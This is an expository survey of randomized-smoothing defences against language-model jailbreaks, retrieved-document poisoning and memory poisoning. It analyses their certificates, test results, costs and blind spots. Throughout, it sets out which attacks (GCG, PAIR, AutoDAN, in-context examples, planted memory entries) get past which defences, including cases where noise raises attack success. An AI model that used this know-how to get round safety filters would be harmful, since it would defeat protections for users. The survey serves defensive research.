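For a fluent jailbreak, there may be no suitable k, because a few typos don't change the meaning of a story. *Breaking the Assumptions* calls the certificate "silent" in such cases, meaning that the theorem remains true but doesn't apply. Robey and colleagues present k-instability as a simplifying assumption and say that SmoothLLM and randomized smoothing are not directly comparable. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), still states the guarantee under the same assumption.

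A smoothing certificate does not require this assumption. It is computed from p_A, which the defender measures on the original harmful request before any attack exists. The term a in SmoothLLM's formula instead describes noisy copies of the attacker's modified version of that request.

The smoothing proof does not guarantee SmoothLLM any protection at its usual settings. With at most 20% of the characters replaced, the noisy copies of the original and altered prompts overlap far too little for a majority vote over ten copies to certify even one changed character. Chen and colleagues needed a threshold near zero and far more copies to certify their character radii.

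*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random words of the user's text and leaves the application's own instructions intact. Its certificate is meant to cover any edits up to a stated number, with no other assumptions about the attack. But this is the February 2026 certificate with the mistaken overlap condition, so its published radii don't hold.

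### Measuring how brittle attacks are

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested k-instability on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it doesn't hold. The attacks' success rate fell steeply with the first few changed characters, but then levelled off above zero. The paper therefore proposes a weaker assumption, which it calls *(k, ε)-unstable*: once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. It follows that

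a ≥ (1 − ε) × P(the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix).

Setting ε to zero restores the original assumption.

The paper gives the example of an organisation that wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. The measured success rate after k character changes to the suffix is roughly 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6 and ε is 0.05. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the prompt's characters changes at least six characters of the suffix in about 98% of copies. The probability a that the attack fails on a given copy is therefore at least 0.93. The paper suggests ten copies, but two are enough by its own formula, because the attack would have to succeed on both, and the probability of that is at most about 0.5%.

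A defender can now measure the revised assumption, and a few surviving attacks no longer contradict it. The original assumption was conservative only below k changes, where it counted every attack as a success. It was too optimistic above k, although the paper calls it "overly conservative".

A weakness of the new guarantee is that the 5% is an average over many attack strings, but the vote stops an attack only if that particular string is brittle. If 95% of strings always failed after six changes and the other 5% always succeeded, the average would still be 5%. But those 5% would succeed on every copy, so no number of copies could stop more than 95% of attacks. The fitted curve also starts at 31% with no changes, which suggests that most of the strings never worked on Llama 2. Among those that did, about one in seven would still work after six changes.

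PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value. The defender must fit a new curve for each combination of model, attack and noise, and the paper assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. The result is better understood as a forecast for a known attack, since a new attack could have a different curve.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of corrupting it

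*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemanticSmooth, which replaces SmoothLLM's random typos with rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. A language model rewrites each copy of the prompt by correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. A small network trained on jailbreaks and harmless instructions chooses which rewrites to use, and the method otherwise works like SmoothLLM.

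They tested it on Vicuna with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, a program that refines hand-written jailbreaks. The table shows the attacks' success rates on 50 harmful requests, and the share of requirements the model met in a separate set of harmless instructions.

| | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
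| SemanticSmooth | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

The first test of SemanticSmooth used attacks prepared in advance against the undefended model, and the defence stopped 80% of the PAIR attacks that had succeeded. When PAIR ran against the defended system itself, SemanticSmooth reduced its success rate from 76% to 34% of requests, a relative reduction of only 55%. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 90% to 42% in this second test.

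Much of the benefit comes from summarising, which can drop the fictional setting that a jailbreak relies on. Summaries alone cut PAIR's success rate to 28% in the first test, while spelling correction alone left it at 52%. The network learned to pick summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks and milder rewrites for harmless prompts, which makes it partly a jailbreak detector. If it misclassified a jailbreak as harmless, the jailbreak would get the milder rewrites and be more likely to succeed.

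SemanticSmooth has no theorem certifying its robustness, and one would be hard to prove. Nobody knows how to calculate the overlap between a language model's paraphrases of two prompts, and changing one word of a prompt might change all of its paraphrases and the network's choice of rewrite.

The rewrites also gave Ji and colleagues some evidence about why gibberish suffixes work. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 attacked prompts, 83 of the suffixes became readable instructions, such as a request for a particular format, tone or programming language. People shown a reply and two paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a suffix is partly an instruction that only the model can interpret, a faithful paraphrase could preserve the jailbreak.

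More recent evidence on fluent jailbreaks is discouraging. In August 2026, *Breaking the Assumptions* reported tests of 100 jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four of the models refused all 100 without any defence. The average success rate across the six models was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with SemanticSmooth. On Microsoft's Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%.

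The paper's suggested explanation is that typos leave the meaning of a jailbreak intact but disturb the surface patterns that trigger a refusal in a weakly trained model. The increase on Phi-4 has a p-value of about 0.03, but the paper compares 30 pairs of models and defences, so one such result could easily be due to chance. The averages are more convincing, and they show no sign of a benefit from either defence.

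### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines random perturbation with rewriting. The defence first corrupts each copy of the prompt with random changes to characters or words, then applies one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites to turn it back into normal text. The idea of repairing corrupted copies comes from denoised smoothing for images. The model replies to each repaired copy, and a judge labels each reply as compliance or refusal. If most replies comply, the system answers the original prompt; otherwise, it returns one of the refusals.

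The table lists reported success rates for ready-made attacks on Vicuna, with instruction-following accuracy in the last column. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

| | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
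| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify improves greatly on SmoothLLM, but SemanticSmooth had already achieved most of that improvement. Every PAIR figure is an even number, which suggests that the test used 50 requests, so the difference between 22% and 20% may be a single request. The gap was wider on GPT-3.5, where PAIR succeeded 24% of the time against SemanticSmooth and 12% against disrupt-and-rectify. When PAIR attacked the defended Vicuna directly, it succeeded 60% of the time against SmoothLLM, 28% against SemanticSmooth and 22% against disrupt-and-rectify.

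The instruction-following column isn't a fair test of the repair step, because disrupt-and-rectify answers the original prompt whenever the vote is to comply, while SmoothLLM answers a corrupted copy. Robey and colleagues had already found that answering the original prompt removes the loss in performance, so some or all of the rise from 19.8% to 36.7% may come from this difference.

In a separate test with 10% noise, changing characters worked better against GCG, while changing words worked better against PAIR. GCG's success rate fell to between 3% and 10% with character changes and to between 17% and 26% with word changes. PAIR's success rate was 72% to 78% with character changes and 50% to 60% with word changes. Because the defender doesn't know which attack is coming, Lin and colleagues choose between the two methods at random.

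### What the word "guaranteed" covers

The guarantee in the title is a theorem about voting. If the model refuses each altered copy with probability a, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε as long as

a ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.89, but the exact calculation for ten copies shows that a = 0.70 is enough. The bound is therefore loose here, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value.

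An attacker can lower the rate at which the model refuses noisy copies of the attacked prompt. If an attack brings that rate down to 0.4, a majority vote over ten copies, with ties counted as refusals, refuses only 37% of the time. With 100 copies, this falls to 3%, because a larger vote more reliably picks whichever answer is more common.

Lin and colleagues try to connect a to the amount of noise by assuming that

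a(q) ≥ a(0) + Lq,

where L is what they call a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant normally limits how fast a quantity can change. Here the inequality has to mean that refusals rise at least as fast as Lq, so that enough noise always stops the attack. That may be a fair description of GCG suffixes. For Phi-4 and fluent jailbreaks, the 2026 audit found more successes with noise than without.

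They argue that repair helps because rewriting changes more of the prompt, so the total number of changes reaches k sooner. But a paraphrase can change nearly every word of a fluent jailbreak and keep the trick intact. A plot of the model's internal representations is also evidence against this explanation, since in the sample they examined, prompts had moved further from their starting point when the defence failed than when it worked.

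### Why surviving an attack is weak evidence

The test results are not fully reassuring, because the attacks could have missed weaknesses. Robey and colleagues argue that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because it needs gradients and the vote doesn't provide any. When they aimed GCG at a simplified stand-in for the defence, the suffixes it produced worked no better than ordinary ones. But this rules out only one search method. PAIR doesn't need gradients, and when it attacked the defended Vicuna directly in tests by Ji and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, it broke SmoothLLM on about half or more of the requests.

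Chen and colleagues ran a stronger white-box attack on fixed and noisy defences. The fixed defences included a filter for improbable text, extra safety instructions and examples of refusals. The table gives the range of robustness across three models, where robustness is the share of requests on which the attack failed.

| Defence | Robustness under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Fixed defences | 0–2% |
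| SmoothLLM's character noise | 62–68% |
| Uniform replacement of tokens | 82–86% |
| Masking | 80–88% |

For most requests, the attack found no suffix that changed the noisy detector's label. Chen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that noise works where fixed defences fail. They conclude that the automated search missed suffixes that change the label, because they know of one it should have found. Adding "do not answer this question" makes a harmful request harmless, and the phrase fits easily within the 20 tokens that the attack could use.

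The likely reason is that the search improves a string step by step, using feedback from the model. A noisy defence makes that feedback vary from one random draw to the next, so a real improvement can look like a setback. The search then takes more computation, but strings that would work still exist, and a better search or a person with a good idea might find them.

The example proves that the measured robustness overestimates how stable the label is. It doesn't show how many harmful prompts could get past the noise, because "do not answer this question" changes the label only by making the prompt harmless.

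Certificates don't show how robust masking is against 20-token suffixes. With the detector's threshold at 0.000046, masking would have to hide more than 60% of the tokens to certify any robustness against a suffix of that length. Chen and colleagues hid at most half of them when they certified suffixes, so the proven robustness against 20 tokens is zero. The true figure for masking could be anywhere from zero to the 80–88% that survived the attack.

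The near-zero scores for fixed defences should also be interpreted with care. Few real attackers have white-box access, so Chen and colleagues still consider fixed defences the most practical available.

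## What the guarantees leave uncovered, and what they cost

The main certificates for harmful requests cover changes to about two tokens anywhere in the request, or a suffix of about six tokens. The suffix attacks that Chen and colleagues ran against the same kinds of defence added 20 tokens, and a jailbreak that sets up a story or a role can add hundreds. The proofs therefore cover typos, a swapped word or a very short suffix, but not most of the attacks that worry developers.

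### Attacks that no word count covers

More noise doesn't close this gap. With the near-zero threshold of 0.000046, masking has to hide 95% of the tokens to cover 200 changes. A 16-token request then has on average less than one visible token per copy, which is too little for any filter to recognise the request.

Even a better proof couldn't usefully certify a filter against long, fluent jailbreaks, because a limit on edits loose enough to include them also includes nearly everything else people write. Suppose a filter flags a harmful 16-token request with a certified radius of 200 edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Since 200 edits can turn the request into any text of up to 200 tokens, the filter would have to flag every prompt that short, including recipes and homework questions.

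Erase-and-check avoids this problem by covering only attacks that add tokens and leave the original request intact. Some fluent attacks do this, such as the in-context attack, which puts several invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before a new request. But if the examples take up 500 tokens and the added block could be anywhere, erase-and-check needs about 133,000 checks for one prompt.

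Noise can make such attacks more effective. Chen and colleagues tried the in-context attack on Vicuna, and without any defence it failed on 66% of requests. They then masked or randomly replaced each token with probability 0.25 and had a diffusion language model repair the prompt. The attack failed on only 30% of requests with masking and 16% with random replacement. The same two defences stopped between 86% and 98% of the optimised attacks on Vicuna, so the problem is specific to the fluent prompt. It also depends on the model. Llama 2 resisted the in-context attack every time, with or without noise, while Llama 3 resisted it 86% of the time without noise and about 70% with it.

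Chen and colleagues suspect that the repair step rewords harmful requests into something less obviously harmful. Putting examples of refusals in the prompt, which involves no noise, raised Vicuna's robustness to 82%.

### When a larger radius is a mistake

Changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake". A filter that flags the first request with a certified radius of one token must also flag the second, so a correct filter must have a certified radius of zero here. Suffixes raise the same problem, because a filter certified against every suffix of a certain length must give the same result when the suffix is "Do not answer this".

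Few people would mind if a filter blocked a bomb request that ends with "Do not answer this", but a filter that blocks cake recipes is useless. This conflict is therefore a smaller problem for the suffix certificates than for the certificates that cover changes anywhere in the text.

A large average radius is a poor goal by itself, because a filter that flags everything has the largest radius. Chen and colleagues note that suffix certificates approach this extreme as the noise increases, and they advise developers to tune the noise level to avoid it. Their check for false alarms used ordinary chat questions, most of which are nothing like a harmful request. A stricter check would use harmless texts that are one or two words away from harmful ones, because a large radius forces errors on those texts.

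A certificate for suffixes of "up to" some length has to hold for every shorter length too. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. It defeats every two-token suffix, but against a one-token suffix it also deletes the last token of the request, which may be the one that matters.

### Measuring meaning instead of words

The obvious remedy is to measure distance by meaning instead of word count, so that a paraphrase is close to the original and "cake" is far from "bomb". One way to try this is to run each prompt through an encoder, a network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the list and passes the result to a classifier. The 2019 theorem then applies unchanged and gives a certified radius in the space of these lists.

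To turn that radius into a guarantee about meaning, someone has to prove two further things about the encoder. It must place every text with the same meaning inside the radius, or an attacker can use a paraphrase that lands outside. It must also keep out every text that deserves a different answer, or the certificate forces a mistake. Both claims have to hold for all possible texts, and the encoder is itself a neural network that an attacker can search for exceptions. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR*, a paper on attacks against the memory of AI systems, that such exceptions are easy to write, because a false claim is a small part of a long, on-topic passage and adding one barely moves the passage's embedding.

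Delattre and colleagues mention a 2024 method called Knowledge Continuity, which measures how smoothly a model behaves over its internal representations. Its guarantee is probabilistic and doesn't cover the worst case within a stated limit, so an attacker could still find cases where it fails.

The alternative is to define which texts count as the same by explicit rules. SAFER did this with a synonym list, and its certificate holds because a computer can calculate the overlap between two synonym sets. A defender could add other rules, such as common misspellings or standard rewordings, as long as the noise mixes the texts that the rules connect. The resulting proof covers only rewrites that somebody has listed. Seferis and colleagues call the choice of a suitable noise distribution for prompts an open problem, because text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise.

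### What more a defender would have to know

Some of the limits would remain even with a perfect filter. The bounds are already the best possible when only p_A is known about the model, so a larger guarantee at the same noise level requires knowing something more about it.

The easiest way to strengthen the guarantee is to use the runner-up's share of the vote as well as the winner's. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a bound using both shares can certify an answer that has less than half of the vote. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, 45% of the vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the radius is 0.18, whereas the simpler formula, which uses only the winner's share, certifies nothing. This helps with tasks that have many possible answers, but not with a filter that chooses between "harmful" and "harmless", because there the runner-up always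 has the rest of the vote.

One can also measure the model under a second noise distribution, which again requires only queries. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes this *double sampling* as a possible way around the limits on large images. But for masked text, a second masking rate can't raise the ceiling, because no masked copy of the original contains the attacker's word.

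Chen and colleagues suggest using a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Suppose f returns a score between 0 and 1, and changing one visible token provably moves the score by at most 0.2. With β = 0.1, each changed token is visible in 90% of copies, so it lowers the average score by at most 0.18. If the average starts at 0.95, it is still at least 0.59 after two changes. A majority threshold would then certify two tokens, whereas masking alone certifies none.

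But a model with this property would hardly need smoothing. If its score on the clean text is 1 and each change can lower it by at most 0.2, two changes leave it at 0.6 or more without any noise. Nearly all of the difficulty is in proving that limit, and ordinary models probably don't satisfy it, since swapping "related" for "connected" flipped an answer. Limits calculated from a network's layers are usually very large, because the layers' amplification factors multiply together. The calculation also requires the weights, so the defender of a closed model can't do it.

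### Large pictures and other norms

A separate set of mathematical limits, from 2020, concerns images. The ℓ2 norm is one of a family of ℓp norms, in which the largest individual changes count for more as p increases. The limiting case, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any one brightness value. Image researchers often test attacks that may change every value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent and identically distributed for each value. For p above 2, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as

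1 / M^(1/2 − 1/p),

where M is the number of values in the picture. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√M. Their proof uses a model that labels pictures by total brightness. If the attacker raises every value by ε, the total rises by Mε, while the standard deviation of the noise in the total is only σ√M. The attack therefore moves the total by √M × ε/σ standard deviations, which increases with the size of the picture.

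Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, because dividing the ℓ2 radius by √M gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. For an ImageNet image, √M is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 only covers changes of up to a third of one brightness step in each pixel value. Covering changes of 8 steps would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12, but the best 2025 result certified 29% of images at radius 3.

A better noise distribution cannot avoid this problem for large p. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that protects every possible base model against ℓ∞ attacks must have a variance that grows in proportion to M in at least 99% of the values, until the noise drowns out the picture. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) works out which shape of noise suits each kind of attack. For example, a cube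 is best when the attacker has a limit on the sum of all the changes. That paper's theorem covers only inputs where the vote is nearly tied, although the same shapes also worked well in experiments.

None of this applies to ℓ2 certificates or to certificates that count changed words. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work that certifies ℓ0 distance with discrete noise. With masking, a long prompt is no harder to certify than a short one with the same p_A.

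### What a certificate costs

Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies for each certified request. With a separate repair step, each copy takes two model calls, one to repair it and one to classify it. That makes two million calls per request and 100 million for their set of 50. At a twentieth of a second per copy, a million copies would take about 14 hours.

Developers can do this work before release, and it doesn't determine what each later answer costs:

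| Task | Noisy copies | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a request | up to 1,000,000 | once per test request |
| Filtering at the near-zero threshold | about 100,000 | for every prompt |
| Voting without a certificate | about 10 | for every prompt |

The certification in the first row is done once, but it covers only the requests and the exact model version that the developer tested. A user who wants a radius for a new question needs a new certification. If the company behind a closed model updates it, p_A may change for every request, and customers may not know that they need to repeat the measurements.

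An uncertified vote takes much less compute than a certified one, but it can still take many times more than a single reply. With ten copies, a defence that also rewrites each copy makes 20 model calls, or 30 if another language model judges the replies. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most smoothing defences against jailbreaks need such a helper model, which developers must then defend too. The paper's own method adds noise to the embeddings and combines the copies token by token as the model writes, so it needs no judge. It can also smooth only the start of the reply. With ten copies and smoothing for the first 20 tokens, a 500-token reply would take 680 token-writing steps instead of 5,000. Customers of a closed model can't use this method because they can't add noise to the model's embeddings.

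Running the copies in parallel reduces the waiting time, but Seferis and colleagues warn that this may not work in production. Companies already fill each batch with queries from different users, so the extra copies would take up space that those queries could use.

### Getting by with fewer copies

Much of the computation goes into finding the largest possible radius, and checking only whether the radius is at least one takes far less. In the 20-word sentence with 4 visible words, certifying one change requires a p_A above 0.70, and 20 copies that all agree are enough to show this with a 0.1% chance of error.

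The next table applies the same reasoning to the safety filter, with β = 0.1, a threshold of 0.000046 and a 1% chance of error. It gives the largest radius the defender can certify if the filter flags every copy.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.955 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99954 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 0.999954 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999954 | 4 |

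Increasing the certified radius by one token takes about ten times as many copies, up to the maximum of four tokens that the noise allows. Going from 100,000 copies to a million doesn't raise that maximum, but it lets a filter with a few dozen misses keep a radius of four. Using fewer copies reduces the radius less for images, where Seferis and colleagues kept about half of it with a hundredth of the copies. They also found that a handful of copies can show that an input has no chance of being certified, which makes a full run unnecessary.

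Ideally, a defender would stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. The usual Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow this because its error probability holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks the count after every copy and stops when it looks favourable will be wrong more often than α. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses *confidence sequences*, bounds that hold at every sample size at once with probability 1 − α, so the defender can check as often as they like. Easy inputs then need few copies, but inputs whose p_A is close to the required value still need many.

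*RRISE*, from June 2026, describes several other ways to reduce computation. Some methods give each input its own budget, and others reuse results from one model when certifying a closely related one, which might reduce the computation needed after a model update. *RRISE* estimates the radius with a surrogate model. This could help decide which inputs to certify fully, but the estimate is only as reliable as the surrogate, which may be wrong about an unusual input.

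### Retrieved documents and stored memories

Many systems give a language model documents to read before it answers, and some let it store notes for later conversations. An attacker can then plant a false or malicious text and wait for the system to retrieve it. Smoothing suits this setting better than it suits single prompts because the defender can hide whole documents instead of individual words, so a fluent 500-word attack in one document counts as one change.

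Two earlier certificates cover fixed collections of documents. According to Sharma, RobustRAG generates answers from separate groups of passages and combines them, guaranteeing a minimum quality if no more than a stated number of passages are malicious. ReliabilityRAG adds a search for documents that don't contradict each other. Both limit how many of the answers one document can affect, without relying on random noise. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) defends the retrieval step and gives a sufficient condition for robustness, but not a smoothing certificate for the final answer.

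Sharma's own method, SMSR, does use smoothing, and it covers memories that accumulate over many sessions. A cryptographic tag on each entry blocks attackers who write to the database directly. The tag can't block a legitimate user who plants an entry through ordinary conversation, so the system retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, picks 5 of them at random, and generates a reply. It does this five times and takes a vote among the replies.

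This is the masking certificate with entries in place of words. One planted entry is absent from 75% of the random selections, two from 55% and three from 40%. The planted text can win a majority only if it appears in at least three of the five selections, which gives these limits on the attack's chance of success:

| Planted entries | Highest chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 40.2% |
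| 3 | 68.4% |

With the defence, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials with one planted entry. Without it, the attack succeeded in at least 93% of trials, though these used a smaller store. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against an uncertified method that compares the model's reply with the one it would produce without its memory.

The vote behind the guarantee depends on a judge that labels each reply correct, malicious or neither. The test scenarios specify the correct answer and the attacker's goal, but a deployed system whose judge knew these things could simply discard the malicious replies. The proof also assumes that a malicious answer needs a majority to win, while the algorithm returns the most common label. With seven replies, three malicious ones can beat two correct ones and two labelled neither. The 7.1% limit that Sharma gives for seven replies should therefore be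 24%, unless the system requires a true majority. With five replies, a malicious minority can at most tie.

This defence also depends on redundancy. If only one of the 20 entries contains the right answer, that entry appears in a quarter of the selections, exactly as often as a single planted entry does, so a majority vote can't protect the answer. Masking couldn't protect the one positive word in a review for the same reason.

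*Prompt injection* is a related attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. Delattre and colleagues present their certificate for text and pictures as a defence against it, and describe the work of Chen and colleagues the same way. Both methods certify that a safety filter keeps its label after a few tokens change. They don't certify that a model will ignore an instruction in a web page, and such an instruction can easily run to several sentences.

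Conversations are even harder to certify, because SMSR's limit applies to one query and each new query draws new random selections. If the chance of a malicious reply is 10.4% each time, an attacker who sends ten queries has a 67% chance of getting at least one. There still seem to be no smoothing certificates for a whole conversation, in which the attacker can adapt each message to the last reply.
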